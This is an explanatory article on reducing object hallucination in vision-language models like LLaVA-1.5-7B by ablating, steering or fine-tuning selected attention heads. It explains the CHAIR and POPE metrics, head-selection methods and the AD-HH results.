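# Switching off, steering or fine-tuning selected attention heads to reduce hallucination in vision-language models

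## What is an attention head, and what can be changed in one?

A vision-language model is a language model that also receives an image. When asked to describe a photograph or answer questions about it, such a model often mentions things that are not there, such as a bench, a fork or a second person. Researchers call this object hallucination. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) restricts the term to mentioning or affirming an object that the image does not contain, and excludes errors about the number, attributes or position of objects.

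Attention heads are the units of the language model that determine how much each earlier word or image patch contributes to the next word. A model of modest size has about a thousand. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and other papers describe attempts to reduce hallucination by changing a small number of heads and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

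### From photograph to caption

These experiments repeatedly use LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model, which has three parts. The vision encoder, a version of the CLIP image network for pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, divides the picture into a 24 by 24 grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. The connector, a small two-layer network, converts those vectors into 576 image tokens, which have the same form the language model uses to represent words. The language model, Vicuna-7B, then produces the text.

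Text enters the language model in the same form. Software splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and assigns each token a vector. The image and text tokens form a single sequence. In the prompts that Yang and colleagues print, this sequence starts with a standing instruction to give helpful and polite answers, followed by the image tokens, the request to describe the image in detail, and whatever part of the answer the model has already produced.

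The model generates its answer one token at a time. At each decoding step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. Under greedy decoding, a common setting in these experiments, the program picks the most likely token and appends it to the sequence. The input for the next token therefore includes the answer so far, which grows while the number of image tokens stays fixed.

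### What one head computes

Vicuna-7B passes the sequence through 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention module with 32 heads, followed by a simpler network that processes each token separately, so the model has 1,024 heads in all. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper behind this architecture, gives the operation that every head performs:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

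The formula is easier to follow for one token at a time. From the current token's vector the head computes a query $q$. From each token in the sequence, up to and including the current one, it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The score of token $j$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the key vector (128 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1, and the head's output $o$ is the average of the values under those weights:

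$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},\qquad o=\sum_j a_j v_j$$

The layer joins its 32 outputs end to end into one vector of 4,096 numbers, multiplies that vector by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the token's running vector. Multiplying a joined vector by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each piece by its own slice of the matrix and adding up:

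$$\text{Concat}(o_1,\dots,o_{32})\,W_O=\sum_{h=1}^{32} o_h W_O^{(h)}$$

Each head thus contributes separately to a sum, and an engineer can alter or remove one head's contribution without changing those of the other 31 in the layer. The change also affects every later layer, because each takes the sum as its input.

The text attention share of a head is the fraction of its attention weight that falls on text tokens at one decoding step, and the image attention share is the fraction that falls on image tokens. The two need not add up to 1. Yang and colleagues, for example, leave out the opening system tokens because these often act as "attention sinks", which draw a large weight but carry little meaning. A head with a low image share can still carry information from the image in its output, because earlier layers have already mixed some of that information into the vectors of the text tokens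 it attends to.

### Two measures of object hallucination

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with those known to be in the image. It comes in two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

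One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photograph without a bench. One of the three objects it mentions (a person, a phone and a bench) is wrong, so CHAIR_I is 0.33. CHAIR_S is 1 because the only caption contains an error. A different model described the same photograph as a woman talking on a cell phone and scored 0 on both metrics. Together, the two captions would have a CHAIR_S of 0.5, because one of the two contains an error, and a CHAIR_I of 0.2, because one of the five objects mentioned is wrong.

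The check covers 80 kinds of object that annotators marked in COCO, a large public collection of photographs. A program matches synonyms to these kinds ("player" becomes "person") and counts an object as present if either the annotators' outlines or the human-written captions include it. The check ignores objects outside the 80 kinds, whether real or invented.

CHAIR also depends on how the evaluators word the request. Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA once for a short caption and once for a brief description. The second wording made the average caption about 40% longer, and CHAIR_S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Longer captions leave more room for error, so a method can lower the score by making captions shorter. Baselines also differ between papers. For unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on 500 COCO images, Yang and colleagues report a CHAIR_S of 51.8%, while Jana, Mittal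 and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, report 47.8%. A method's score is therefore best compared with the baseline in its own paper.

Li and colleagues built POPE to avoid the dependence on prompt and length. It is a set of yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about absent ones. Evaluators choose the absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset (the "popular" split), or from the objects that most often appear together with those in the picture (the "adversarial" split). For a photograph of a dining table without chairs, a question about a chair would be a typical adversarial one.

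Half the correct answers are yes and half are no, so a model that always answers yes gets only 50% accuracy. On the random split, the original LLaVA answered yes 95% of the time and reached 54% accuracy. F1, the other usual score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and penalizes this habit less, giving a model that always answers yes about 67%. LLaVA-1.5-7B does much better, with F1 scores of 87.3% on the random split and 84.2% on the adversarial one, as Liu and colleagues report in their paper on that model. They attribute the earlier model's tendency to answer yes to a lack of short-answer questions in training.

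Researchers still use both measures. Jana and colleagues report both CHAIR and POPE, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) supplements POPE with questions about photographs from another collection, Pascal VOC, asking about three absent objects for every one present. A POPE answer is a single word, so the heads have almost no earlier output to attend to, whereas errors in the captions that CHAIR scores can build on a hundred words of the model's own text.

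### Raising attention to the image everywhere

In *Paying More Attention to Image*, Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) made an early attempt to reduce hallucination through attention, without selecting particular heads. They took captions in which a model had hallucinated an object, removed the image, and had the model continue from the text before the hallucinated word. In a substantial proportion of cases, the model named the same object again. They call this "text inertia" and conclude that the model often continues its own text while relying too little on the image.

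Later measurements are consistent with this. Jana and colleagues sorted about 3,000 object words from LLaVA-1.5-7B captions by the average attention score that image tokens received as the model produced each word. About 28% of the words in the lowest-scoring group were hallucinations, compared with roughly 9 to 12% in the groups with more attention to the image. This is a correlation, and the scores are averaged over all heads in a layer, so the result doesn't show which heads are involved.

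The remedy of Liu, Zheng and Chen, PAI, is a form of global rescaling: it raises attention to image tokens in all heads of the layers it covers. At each decoding step, for the current token only, it changes the score of every image token before the softmax:

$$s_j' = s_j+\alpha\,|s_j|$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and PAI uses 0.5 for LLaVA. Suppose a head attends to only four tokens, two image tokens with a score of 1 and two text tokens with a score of 2. The exponentials are 2.72 for each image token and 7.39 for each text token, so the image share is 5.44 / 20.22, or 27%. PAI raises the image scores from 1 to 1.5, so each image token's exponential becomes 4.48 and the image share rises to 8.96 / 23.74, or 38%. The text tokens lose weight even though their scores stay the same, because the weights must sum to 1.

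Adding $\delta$ to every image score multiplies the ratio of image weight to text weight by $e^{\delta}$, which makes the method sensitive to $\alpha$. The method uses an $\alpha$ of 0.6 for the model Shikra but only 0.2 for MiniGPT-4, whose connector compresses the picture into 32 image tokens. Testing on LLaVA stopped at 0.7 because its responses had become too unbalanced.

Liu and colleagues deliberately did not select heads for PAI. They knew of Inference-Time Intervention, which ranks heads in text-only models and acts on the highest-ranking ones, but argued that their own rule makes ranking unnecessary because heads with low attention values receive a smaller increase. This holds only for positive scores. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a score of −4 becomes −2, an increase four times as large as the one from 1 to 1.5. Strongly negative scores are probably common, since Jana and colleagues set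 their threshold for adequate attention to the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B at an average score of −5.

PAI does select layers. It skips the shallow layers, where the attention sink at the start of the sequence is weak, and applies the change only after the token vectors have settled and the sink has formed, on the reasoning that a sink indicates spare attention weight. PAI also has a second component, which does not involve heads. The model computes its prediction again without the image, and the program subtracts a small multiple of that prediction from the normal one, which penalises words that are likely from the text alone. PAI's published results therefore combine the effects of two changes, and one cannot credit them to rescaling alone.

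A comparison in the appendix of the PAI paper has the same difficulty. Adding a constant of 1 to every image token, instead of an amount proportional to its score, raised LLaVA's CHAIR_S from 46.2% to 52.8%. PAI lowered it to 23.4%, but PAI also used the subtraction.

### Operations on a single head

PAI acts on every head in a layer, whereas a head-level intervention acts only on heads identified beforehand. Four operations are available.

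**Zeroing part of the attention weights.** After the softmax, the program sets a head's weights on text tokens to zero and keeps those on image tokens. In the four-token example, this removes the 73% on text, so the output comes only from the image tokens, which keep their weight of 27%. Blocking the text tokens before the softmax would instead shift their weight to the image tokens, which would then hold 100%. A milder version multiplies the text weights by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5, the image tokens hold 42% of the remaining weight.

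**Scaling the output.** The program multiplies the head's output $o$ by a number. Multiplying by zero removes the head's contribution, which researchers call ablation. Some researchers instead replace the output with the head's average output. A number between 0 and 1 weakens the head, and a number above 1 strengthens it. The text and image parts scale together, so their ratio within the head stays at 73 to 27, but the head's weight in the layer's sum changes. Jana and colleagues mention SPIN, a method that suppresses heads with little attention to the image.

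**Adding a vector to the output.** The new output is $o+\beta v$, where the shift vector $v$ is a fixed list of 128 numbers and $\beta$ sets its strength. The head's attention weights at that layer and step do not change. The shift moves the output in a direction researchers have worked out in advance, for instance away from outputs typical of hallucinated words and towards those typical of correct ones. ICT, another method in Jana and colleagues' survey of earlier work, shifts selected heads this way.

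**Training the head's weights.** A head has three matrices that produce its queries, keys and values, and a slice of the output matrix. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these contain about 2.1 million weights per head. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights on example captions while almost everything else in the model stays frozen. The trained model then runs without extra code, whereas the other operations need extra code at each decoding step.

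All four changes could be applied to every head at once. The main reason to change only a few is that heads appear to do different work, and some matter much more for hallucination than others. Changing every head would also affect those that keep sentences grammatical and coherent, and a change strong enough to correct one head may be too strong for another. More attention to the image may not be the right correction in every case, since *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) reports two attention patterns during hallucination, one with too much weight on text and one with too much on the image. Training only a few heads also means updating far fewer parameters, as twenty of the 1,024 heads (about 2%) hold about 42 million of the model's seven billion.

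Researchers first have to find the heads to change, usually with labelled images, and heads that matter for one model or one kind of picture may not matter for another. An improvement after editing twenty chosen heads does not show that the choice was right, because editing any twenty might have helped. Researchers test for this with a random-head control, applying the same change to the same number of heads drawn at random.

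## How are the heads to act on chosen?

Researchers who edit LLaVA-1.5-7B often change only 20 or 30 of its 1,024 heads. They find these heads in two main ways. One is to remove a head and measure how much less probable the hallucinated words become. The other is to pick the heads that put little attention weight on the image. Removal tests whether a head contributes to the error, but it takes far more computation than comparing attention weights. Other methods train small classifiers on the heads' outputs, measure how each head responds to changes in the image, or choose heads anew for every word.

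### Removing one head at a time

Yang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 1,500 photographs from the COCO training set. They compared the objects in the captions with the labels, which gave them a list of hallucinated words and a list of correct ones. They then set the output of one component to zero, kept the caption as it was, and computed the probability of each object word again. A component's influence score is the average drop in probability over the hallucinated words:

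$$I_c=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{hallucinated}}\left[P_M(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})-P_{M\setminus c}(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $P_M$ is the probability the intact model assigns to a hallucinated word, $P_{M\setminus c}$ is the probability without component $c$, and $m$ is the number of hallucinated words. Both probabilities depend on the image $v$, the request $x$ and the caption before that word, $y_{<t}$. A high score means the component made the model more likely to name objects that are not in the picture. Because the caption stays fixed, the score does not show what the model would have written without the component.

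Yang and colleagues first applied this to whole modules. Removing an attention module lowered the probability of hallucinated words about 3.5 times as much as removing an MLP, the simpler network that follows it in each layer, even though attention modules have half as many parameters. This led them to look for the cause in the heads. The comparison covers only hallucinated words, so it does not show whether attention modules matter just as much for correct words.

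The same problem arises with single heads. Some heads support object words of every kind, and removing one of them makes hallucinated and correct words alike less probable. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract the average drop for correct words, which gives the contrastive influence score:

$$I_h^{\text{contrastive}}=I_h^{\text{hallucinated}}-I_h^{\text{correct}}$$

Suppose a photograph shows a cup on a table, and the caption mentions a cup and a fork. The invented probabilities below show what removing either of two heads might do.

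| | "fork" (not in the image) | "cup" (in the image) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Without head A | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Without head B | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Head B has the higher influence score, 0.08 against 0.06 for head A. But removing B also lowers the probability of "cup" by 0.10, so its contrastive score is −0.02. Removing A lowers the probability of "cup" by only 0.01, so its contrastive score is 0.05. Head A is therefore the better target, since removing B would lower the probability of the correct word more than that of the wrong one.

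Real effects are much smaller. The scale on the paper's map of all 1,024 heads runs from −0.01 to 0.01, or one percentage point of probability in either direction. Yang and colleagues select heads by rank rather than by a cut-off score, taking the top 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the top 10 in MiniGPT-4, where fewer heads stand out. Most of the top 20 are in the middle and deep layers, but so are most of the bottom 20, which they call non-hallucination heads, so a head's depth does not show which kind it is.

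### How stable is the ranking?

Yang and colleagues repeated the ranking with smaller samples and with other measures of the effect. The ranking from 500 samples had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from 1,000, where 1 means an identical order. They conclude that 500 samples are enough, since using more changed little.

Replacing a head's output with its average, instead of zero, gave scores that correlated at 0.96 with the original ones. Measuring the drop in log-probability instead of probability gave a somewhat lower correlation, 0.89. Testing with averages is useful because later layers do not normally receive an output of exactly zero, and that unusual input could cause some of the measured effect. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses averages for this reason.

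All three figures describe the ranking of all the heads, but the intervention uses only the top 20. Some heads could enter or leave the top 20 without changing the correlation much. If the 500 samples were among the 1,000, the overlap would also have raised the first figure.

The best evidence for the contrastive score is an experiment in which Yang and colleagues chose 20 heads by each score and switched off their text attention whenever it was too high. CHAIR_S fell from 51.8% to 41.8% with heads chosen by the plain influence score, and to 29.6% with heads chosen by the contrastive score. The treatment was otherwise the same, so the difference comes from which heads were chosen.

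### What hallucination heads have in common

The heads that Yang and colleagues found in this way attended mostly to text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, their text attention was 4.75 times their image attention, compared with 1.35 times for non-hallucination heads. Text here includes both the request and the caption generated so far. In MiniGPT-4, the top three hallucination heads also favoured text much more than their non-hallucination counterparts did.

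Some of this pattern seems to come from Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA. Yang and colleagues gave Vicuna the same request and caption, with a placeholder where the image would be, and compared how the heads in the two models distributed attention over the caption. The cosine similarity (1 means the same pattern) was 0.84 for the top hallucination head and 0.63 for the top non-hallucination head. Between MiniGPT-4 and its base model, Llama-2-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.93 and 0.59.

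They also repeated the training stage that teaches LLaVA to follow instructions about images, using the same 665,000 examples. Over about 5,000 steps, the attention patterns of the top three hallucination heads changed more slowly than those of the top three non-hallucination heads.

One plausible explanation is that these heads still predict words much as they did in the text-only model. After "table" and "cup", "fork" is a likely word whatever the picture shows. The evidence for this is weaker than for the ranking, because the similarity is clearest in the most prominent heads and the training comparison covers only three heads of each kind.

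### Can attention share replace removal?

If hallucination heads rely heavily on text, picking the heads with the lowest image attention share might be enough. This would take much less compute, because a single run of the model gives the attention weights of every head, whereas removing heads one at a time takes a separate run for each head and caption, or about 1.5 million runs for 1,500 captions.

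Yang and colleagues advise against selecting heads for their heavy reliance on text, which they consider a symptom of hallucination heads. They point to head 4 in layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which relies heavily on text but has no influence on hallucination. Such heads may simply keep the text fluent and coherent.

Researchers first had this debate about text-only models. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts, Serrano and Smith showed in 2019 that attention patterns do not reliably indicate which inputs a model's decision depends on. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model's computation, and that intervention is needed to tell the difference.

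Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, give a mathematical version of the argument. A head's output, the sum of $a_j v_j$, splits into a part from image tokens and a part from text tokens. The effect of the image part on the model's decision is approximately

$$\Delta^{\text{image}}\approx\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{image}}a_j\,(g\cdot v_j)$$

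where $g$ is a gradient, a vector that describes how the decision changes when the head's output changes slightly. The image attention share is the sum of the $a_j$ alone and leaves out $g\cdot v_j$ altogether. A head can therefore put all its weight on the image and have no effect, either because every product $g\cdot v_j$ is zero or because positive and negative products cancel. If most of the products are negative, the image part makes the word less likely. Cheng and colleagues prove that the same attention weights are compatible with effects of opposite sign.

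Another difficulty is that, because of the softmax, the image share can rise just because the text tokens score lower. If the text scores in the earlier four-token example fall from 2 to 1, the image share rises from 27% to 50%, although the image scores and values haven't changed.

On the popular split of POPE, Cheng and colleagues also found that image attention share had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the size of the image part's effect, and 0.53 with the image part's portion of the head's total effect. The share therefore moderately predicts how strongly the image part acts, but it barely predicts whether the effect is positive or negative. The effect was negative in 50.3% of all cases, and in 51.5% of the tenth of cases with the highest image shares.

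Cheng and colleagues regard the 51.5% as evidence that visual content often works against the model's decision. But for yes/no questions, their decision score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a negative effect is a push towards "no", which is the right answer to half of the questions in POPE. The figure therefore confirms that attention share does not show which way a head pushes the answer, but it does not show that half of these heads mislead the model.

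### Comparing each head with its own normal pattern

A head that suddenly stops attending to the image may be malfunctioning, although always attending to text may be normal for other heads. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each head with its own behaviour on correct words. It measures how the head divides its attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's output so far. The average division over correct words is the head's "faithful role", and a departure from it at a hallucinated word is a "role-break".

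No simple attention measure was consistently related to hallucination across LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B on COCO captions and POPE questions. Within a single model and task, more attention to the image went with hallucination in some heads and with correct words in others. The direction of the relationship also reversed between the captions and the questions. A rule that picks heads for low image attention would therefore be unreliable across tasks.

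The departures themselves were fairly consistent, with some heads regularly more affected than others. Wang and colleagues split the data in two and selected the 10% of heads that departed most in one half. In the other half, these heads accounted for 21 to 33% of the total squared departure, compared with 10 to 12% expected by chance. The remaining 90% of heads still accounted for at least two-thirds of the total.

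A linear classifier given the departures of all heads separated hallucinated from correct words well. Its AUC ranged from 0.904 to 0.985 across the four combinations of model and task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Averaging attention over the heads in each layer consistently made prediction worse, so the useful information is in which heads change.

Wang and colleagues found three groups of hallucinated words in LLaVA's captions: those with unusually high attention to the image, unusually high attention to the model's own text, or unusually low attention to the image. This agrees with the two opposite patterns reported in *Modality Bias in LVLMs*.

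Wang and colleagues' results are more useful for detecting hallucinations than for choosing heads to edit. They did not intervene on individual heads, and they acknowledge that a role-break could cause the hallucination, result from it, or be part of an attempted self-correction.

### Using attention first and removal second

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) combine the two approaches in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, using attention to find candidate heads and removal to test them. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 200 COCO images and recorded how much each of its 1,024 heads attended to the image at every object word. They then ranked the heads by how much less they attended to the image at hallucinated words than at correct ones. Because the ranking is based on this difference, a head that attends to text all the time does not rank highly for that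 reason alone.

In the second stage, Sandhu and colleagues removed the strongest candidates one at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of the hallucinated words. They ran the same test on heads outside the shortlist, so that they could reject a candidate if removing it had little effect. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effects, which lie in 19 of the 32 layers.

This procedure saves computation, but its second stage does not compare hallucinated words with correct ones. A head that supports all object words, like head B in the invented example, could therefore pass this stage. Yang and colleagues obtained much weaker results when they left out this comparison. The attention ranking does include it, which may exclude some of these heads. The procedure also uses only 200 images, while Yang and colleagues recommend 500.

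The exact number of heads seems less important. Sandhu and colleagues measured a CHAIR_S of about 24% with either the top 16 or the top 32 heads.

### When heads compensate for each other

Yang et al. and Sandhu et al. both remove heads one at a time, which can miss heads that compensate for each other. Suppose two heads both make "fork" more likely after "cup". Removing either one lowers the probability of "fork" only from 0.40 to 0.39, because the other compensates, but removing both lowers it to 0.20. Each head has an influence score of 0.01 and may rank low, although together they account for half of the word's probability.

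McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this kind of compensation in text-only models. In *The Hydra Effect*, they removed one attention layer and found that another made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect when individual heads are removed, especially in later layers, though the repair is incomplete.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) examines how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the bag to". The model relies mainly on three heads that copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. When the researchers removed all three, later heads changed their contributions and restored part of the answer. Two heads that normally hold back copied words accounted for 39% of this repair.

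Kim and colleagues found signs of the same problem in vision-language models. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the main object in each of 200 images, all of which it could label correctly, and blocked the flow of image information through one head at a time. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's score.

They therefore blocked many heads at once, in many different combinations, and fitted a linear regression to the results:

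$$\hat{\pi}(x)=x^{\top}\theta+b$$

Each entry of $x$ is 1 if a head is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the predicted score of the correct answer. The coefficient $\theta$ for a head estimates its contribution across all these combinations of intact and blocked heads. This simple model explained more than 77% of the variation in the score on average in each of the ten vision-language models tested. Heads with larger coefficients did not necessarily have more attention on the image, which supports the case against choosing heads by attention share.

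Kim and colleagues then tested the ranking in two ways. They first blocked every head and restored the most important ones until the answer's score reached 80% of normal. They then started with every head intact and blocked the most important ones until the score fell below 20%. In both tests their ranking needed fewer heads than rankings based on removing single heads or on attention to the image. But blocking the answer took many more heads than restoring it, and the gap grew with model size. This suggests that a small group of heads can be enough to produce an answer, even though many others can produce it without them.

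*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) adjusts all heads together. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trains the gates, with the rest of the model frozen, to make the correct text as probable as possible. Heads whose gates stay open help with the task, and heads whose gates close interfere with it. To identify irrelevant heads, it trains the gates twice, with a slight push towards 1 and then towards 0, and looks for gates that follow the push.

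Nam and colleagues repeated this from ten random starting points on text-only Llama 3 models, using tasks in syntax, common sense and mathematics. Across all tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run, but few did so in every run. Interfering heads are the closest counterpart to hallucination heads, and at most 1.3% of heads interfered in every run for any model and task. Different sets of heads can evidently perform the same task, and whether a head is harmful depends partly on which others are active.

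These experiments concern text-only tasks or correct answers about images, so they do not show how much compensation occurs when a vision-language model hallucinates. They do show why a ranking of heads may be incomplete even if it is stable. Yang and colleagues remove one head at a time from an otherwise intact model, but their intervention changes up to 20 heads at once, and the combined effect need not equal the sum of the individual effects. The fall in CHAIR_S to 29.6% shows that the 20 heads are useful targets as a group, but neither this result nor a better result than a random-head control would show that they are the best 20.

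Compensation could also affect comparisons between models. Yang and colleagues counted the heads that scored above a quarter of the highest contrastive score in each model. They found 42 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, 37 in the 13-billion and 10 in the 34-billion. They suggest that larger models learn more correct behaviour from their training data and depend less on language habits. But Kim and colleagues found more redundant heads in larger models, so removing one head at a time may also miss more of the heads involved in larger models.

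## What happens when text-reliant heads are switched off?

Yang and colleagues call their method adaptive deactivation of hallucination heads, or AD-HH. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it removes attention to text from the 20 heads with the highest contrastive influence scores, but only at decoding steps where that attention is high. This lowered LLaVA's CHAIR_S on COCO from 51.8% to 29.6%, but helped MiniGPT-4 much less.

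### One decoding step

At each decoding step, the model first computes the attention weights of a hallucination head in the usual way, including the softmax. The program then adds up the weights on text tokens, which are the tokens of the request and of the answer so far:

$$I_h^{\text{text}}=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{text}}a_j$$

If this sum exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the program sets all those weights to zero before the head averages its values. Otherwise, the head works as normal, as the other 1,004 heads always do. After trying a range of values, Yang and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.4 for LLaVA and 0.5 for MiniGPT-4, where the method covers only 10 heads.

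Suppose two of the 20 heads divide their attention as follows at the step where LLaVA might write "fork". The numbers are invented, but head A's ratio of text attention to image attention is close to the average Yang and colleagues measured in hallucination heads.

| | Text | Image | System prompt | Effect of AD-HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.25 | Text weights become 0 |
| Head B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | None |

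The rule removes either all of a head's text attention or none of it. A head with a text share of 0.41 loses it all, while a head at 0.39 keeps it all. The program checks each head again at each step, so head A may lose its text attention for "fork" and regain it for the next word.

The threshold probably takes effect more often towards the end of a caption, when the heads have more of the answer to attend to. The paper does not report how often they cross it.

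### What remains of the head's output

"Switching off" is a slight exaggeration, because the head still contributes something. With the system prompt counted separately, the division of the output that Cheng and colleagues use becomes

$$o=o_{\text{image}}+o_{\text{text}}+o_{\text{system}}$$

Setting the text weights to zero removes $o_{\text{text}}$ and leaves the other two parts unchanged. AD-HH therefore stops the head from adding information from the text to the layer's sum, but it does not make the head attend more to the picture. In head A, the image tokens still have a weight of 0.13.

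This holds only if the program leaves the remaining weights alone rather than renormalising them, which means dividing each by their total so that they add up to 1 again. Yang and colleagues set the weights to zero after the softmax and mention no renormalising step. Without that step, Head A's weights add up to 0.38, so its output can be at most 38% as long as its longest value vector. The output will usually be shorter than before, though it could be longer if the text part had been cancelling the other parts.

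The system tokens raise a similar question. Yang and colleagues leave them out when they measure text attention, but they do not say how AD-HH treats them. Head A could therefore end up with any of these weights:

| | Weights left as they are | Weights renormalised |
|---|---|---|
| System tokens kept | image 0.13, system 0.25 | image 0.34, system 0.66 |
| System tokens also set to zero | image 0.13 | image 1.00 |

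In the most extreme version, renormalising makes the image part almost eight times as large, so it would combine two interventions, removing text and strengthening the image. Keeping the system tokens and renormalising would mostly amplify the system prompt, which is the same for every picture.

Whether system tokens count as text also affects which heads cross the threshold. If they do, head B has a text share of 0.60 and loses its text attention as well. System tokens often draw a large weight, so with a threshold of 0.4 the conditional rule might then apply at nearly every step. Leaving them out fits the paper's definition of text attention better, but there is also a case for suppressing them. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) treats excessive attention to the system prompt as a cause of hallucination and reduces it in selected heads.

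### Why the deactivation is conditional

A simpler method is to remove the text attention of the 20 heads at every step. Yang and colleagues tested this by multiplying the text weights by a factor they gradually lowered from 1 to 0. Hallucination decreased, but when the factor reached 0, so did BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with reference captions.

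The loss was small, about one BLEU point at most, since the whole scale of the plot runs from 17.2 to 18.2. BLEU is also a crude measure of quality, because a good caption can use different words from the reference. Still, one would expect a drop if these heads also help to keep sentences coherent. For example, a head must attend to the preceding words to help predict a noun after "a slice of".

The threshold limits this damage by leaving a head on when it relies less on text. Yang and colleagues compared conditional with permanent deactivation for the top 20, 25, 30 and 35 heads. For the same number of heads, conditional deactivation gave a better combination of CHAIR_I and BLEU. This is good evidence for the threshold because both versions targeted the same heads.

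AD-HH does not entirely prevent the loss in caption quality. It barely changed LLaVA's BLEU score on COCO, from 17.9 to 17.8, but lowered it from 24.6 to 23.1 on a second photo dataset, Nocaps. One caption printed in the paper, of a public toilet, ends mid-phrase with "designed to accommodate multiple users at."

### How many heads?

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of heads they switched off, up to 40 in LLaVA and 20 in MiniGPT-4. Hallucination kept falling as the number rose, but beyond a certain point text quality fell too. They settled on 20 heads for LLaVA and 10 for MiniGPT-4 as the best compromise.

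This pattern fits the ranking of the heads. The top heads support hallucinated words much more than correct ones, but the difference shrinks further down the list. Removing text attention from each additional head therefore helps less, but may harm the sentence just as much. The number 20 is a choice about how much quality to give up, and does not mean that LLaVA has exactly 20 hallucination heads.

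The settings may also suit the test images unusually well. Yang and colleagues took both the 500 images for their scaling experiments and the 500 for their main results from the COCO validation set. They do not say whether these were the same images, or which images they used to find the thresholds. If the sets overlap, the COCO results are somewhat too favourable. The Nocaps results are less exposed to this problem.

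### Results on captions

Yang and colleagues asked both models to describe 500 images from COCO and 500 from the part of Nocaps with objects that COCO does not cover. For both sets, they selected the heads using COCO training images and limited answers to 128 tokens.

They compared AD-HH with ordinary greedy decoding and five other methods:

- DoLA compares the predictions of different layers, and its designers built it to make text-only models more factual.
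- OPERA searches over several possible continuations and penalises those that lean too heavily on a few "summary" tokens in the text.
- VCD computes each prediction twice, with the original image and a distorted one, and favours words that depend on the original.
- LURE uses another model to revise the finished caption.
- HALC uses an object detector to check words against different parts of the picture.

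Each cell below gives CHAIR_S followed by CHAIR_I, in per cent. Lower is better.

| | Greedy | DoLA | OPERA | VCD | LURE | HALC | AD-HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, COCO | 51.8 / 13.3 | 53.8 / 13.9 | 50.2 / 14.5 | 55.4 / 15.7 | 51.2 / 13.4 | 50.2 / 12.4 | 29.6 / 8.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, COCO | 40.6 / 13.7 | 41.0 / 13.8 | 35.2 / 12.8 | 38.8 / 14.8 | 46.4 / 14.2 | 36.4 / 11.8 | 35.2 / 11.7 |
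| LLaVA, Nocaps | 43.2 / 14.3 | 42.0 / 13.7 | 44.2 / 14.4 | 43.6 / 14.4 | 41.8 / 14.4 | 40.2 / 12.2 | 35.6 / 9.4 |
| MiniGPT-4, Nocaps | 57.4 / 20.0 | 57.2 / 20.4 | 46.2 / 16.2 | 48.2 / 17.5 | 55.8 / 19.6 | 53.0 / 18.0 | 46.8 / 16.2 |

AD-HH lowered LLaVA's CHAIR_S on COCO by 22 points, while none of the five other methods lowered it by as much as two. In a further comparison, the best alternative, which uses the CLIP image network to guide decoding, had a CHAIR_S of 39.2%. On Nocaps, AD-HH lowered CHAIR_S by only 7.6 points but still did better than every other method in the table, so switching off the heads found on COCO also helps with unfamiliar objects.

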